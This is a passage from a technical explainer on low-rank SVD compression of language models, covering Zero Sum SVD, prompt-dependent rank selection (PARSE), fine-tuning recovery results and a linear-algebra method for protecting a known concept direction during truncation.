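Here σ_i, u_i and v_i come from the SVD of WS, and G is the gradient of the calibration loss with respect to W. A negative ΔL_i means that removing the piece should improve the model.

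Zero Sum SVD then removes pieces one at a time. At each step it considers the weakest remaining piece of each matrix. It also keeps a running total of the predicted changes. If the total is above zero, it removes a piece with a small predicted decrease. Otherwise it removes one with a small predicted increase. It stops when the model reaches the required size, so matrices with many harmless pieces end up with lower ranks. In LLaMA-7B, the method cut the query and key matrices more than a uniform rule would have, and the MLP matrices less.

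When LLaMA-7B was compressed to 60% of its size, cutting the pieces whose removal was predicted to help most gave a perplexity of 369,350, compared with 11.4 for the zero-sum rule. The estimates are evidently unreliable when the predicted changes are large. Cutting the pieces with the smallest predicted changes, whether increases or decreases, gave 12.0, so balancing increases against decreases accounts for only a small part of the method's success.

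The same balancing can hide damage to a rare concept. Suppose removing a piece would raise the loss by 2 nats on the 1 in 10,000 tokens that involve the concept and lower it by 0.0002 nats on all the others. The average change is almost zero, so the piece looks safe to remove even though the concept depends on it.

Abbasi and colleagues did not test particular concepts. With their method, LLaMA-7B compressed to 80% of its size averaged 50% accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests, compared with 44% for SVD-LLM and 55% for the original model. Accuracy was 12 points higher than with SVD-LLM on easy science questions, but 24% with both methods on mathematics questions.

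### Choosing directions for each prompt

All these methods make one choice for every future prompt. Zhu and colleagues propose PARSE, which chooses again for each prompt, in response to the uneven damage they had found. For an input x, a compressed matrix computes

$$\hat{W}x = \sum_{i \in R(x)} \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i$$

where R(x) is a set of K pieces that depends on the prompt. A rare concept's piece could therefore stay out of use most of the time and return when a prompt needs it.

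A small network called a router scores each piece and keeps the K with the highest scores. It learns from text in C4 to choose pieces that reproduce the original matrix's output. But a router that scores every piece of a 4096 by 4096 matrix would have about 16.8 million weights, as many as the matrix itself. Zhu and colleagues store the router's choices for a sample of prompts so that they don't have to run it for each new one. A new prompt gets the choice stored for the most similar prompt in the sample, and the model uses the same pieces throughout its answer.

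This shortcut works well on average. Similar prompts tended to get similar sets of pieces (rank correlation 0.78), and at least 86% of the initial set remained the right choice over 60 further tokens. But for rare concepts, it could bring back the confusion the method is meant to avoid. A question about Niger might get the pieces stored for a question about Nigeria, which may not include the ones that distinguish the two countries. A concept that first comes up partway through an answer also has no influence on the choice.

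Keeping more pieces available also takes more memory. If a 4096 by 4096 matrix kept all its pieces for the router to choose from, the two matrices that store them would take twice as much space as the original. The method can still make the model faster, but it saves memory only if the pool is much smaller.

Zhu and colleagues report that PARSE raised average task accuracy by up to 10% when they added it to four existing SVD methods. They measured perplexity on three collections of text and accuracy on seven standard tasks. A more direct test of the idea would be to take rare facts that the model loses under a fixed truncation and count how many return when the prompt determines which pieces are kept.

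### Can fine-tuning bring lost concepts back?

Engineers often retrain a model after compressing it. Hsu and colleagues tested this on BERT by reducing its transformer matrices to a third of their rank, then fine-tuning the model on each task's training data.

| Task | Original | Plain SVD, before and after fine-tuning | FWSVD, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 56.2 | 2.7, 40.5 | 13.5, 49.4 |
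| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 84.7 | 35.6, 82.8 | 52.8, 83.0 |
| Finding names (CoNLL) | 94.1 | 12.0, 92.4 | 49.6, 93.2 |
| Rating sentence similarity (STS-B) | 88.5 | 26.8, 85.7 | 68.6, 87.0 |

After fine-tuning, most scores recovered almost completely, but those for grammar judgements did not. A better truncation still helped, particularly on that task. We can't tell how much of the recovery came from abilities that survived in damaged form and how much came from abilities the model relearned from thousands of examples. The distinction matters more for a general language model, because no fine-tuning text of reasonable size can cover every fact that compression might have removed.

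Lavrinovics and colleagues fine-tuned general models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, after compressing them with SVD. At 75% of its size, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still scored well below the original:

| Test | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 79.6% | 63.9% | 64.5% |
| Everyday physical tasks | 81.0% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 80.1% | 61.4% | 61.5% |

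Distillation from the original model made little difference, perhaps because it transfers only the knowledge that the training text involves. Again, the scores are for whole tests rather than individual facts.

Abbasi and colleagues use a much shorter repair. After truncation, they change the weights in one step along the gradient of the calibration loss and truncate again, and they can repeat the process. On LLaMA-7B compressed to 40% of its original size, ten rounds reduced perplexity from 45.2 to 18.5 on WikiText-2 and from 213 to 77 on C4. But average accuracy rose only from 32% to 35%, far below the original 55%, so a repair can evidently improve predictions on ordinary text a great deal while restoring very few correct answers.

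### Protecting a known concept

If researchers can find a concept's direction in a matrix's inputs, they can protect it exactly with ordinary linear algebra. Let c be that direction, with length one, and let T_{r−1} mean truncation to rank r − 1. The matrix

$$W' = (Wc)\,c^{\top} + T_{r-1}\!\left(W(I - cc^{\top})\right)$$

has a rank of at most r and gives W′c = Wc, so its output along the concept direction doesn't change at all. To keep two concepts distinct, c should be the direction of the difference between them.

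Protecting one concept this way damages others. For a matrix with singular values of 10, 5, 2 and 1, truncation to rank 2 normally keeps v₁ and v₂, which leaves a squared weight error of 5. Protecting a concept along v₃ means keeping v₁ and v₃ instead, which raises the error to 26 and removes a concept along v₂. In a large matrix, protecting one direction adds much less error, because the increase in squared error is at most the square of the weakest singular value that plain truncation would have kept.

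The guarantee covers one matrix with undamaged inputs. Compressing earlier layers can change those inputs, and many concepts depend on several directions or on the non-linear step in the MLP. An engineer would therefore have to protect the concept in every matrix it depends on, then check the model's answers.

The number of concepts that can be protected this way is also limited. A 4096 by 4096 matrix compressed by 20% keeps about 1,638 directions. Protecting ten unrelated concepts would use less than 1% of them, but protecting a thousand would use 61%, leaving 638 for everything else the matrix does.
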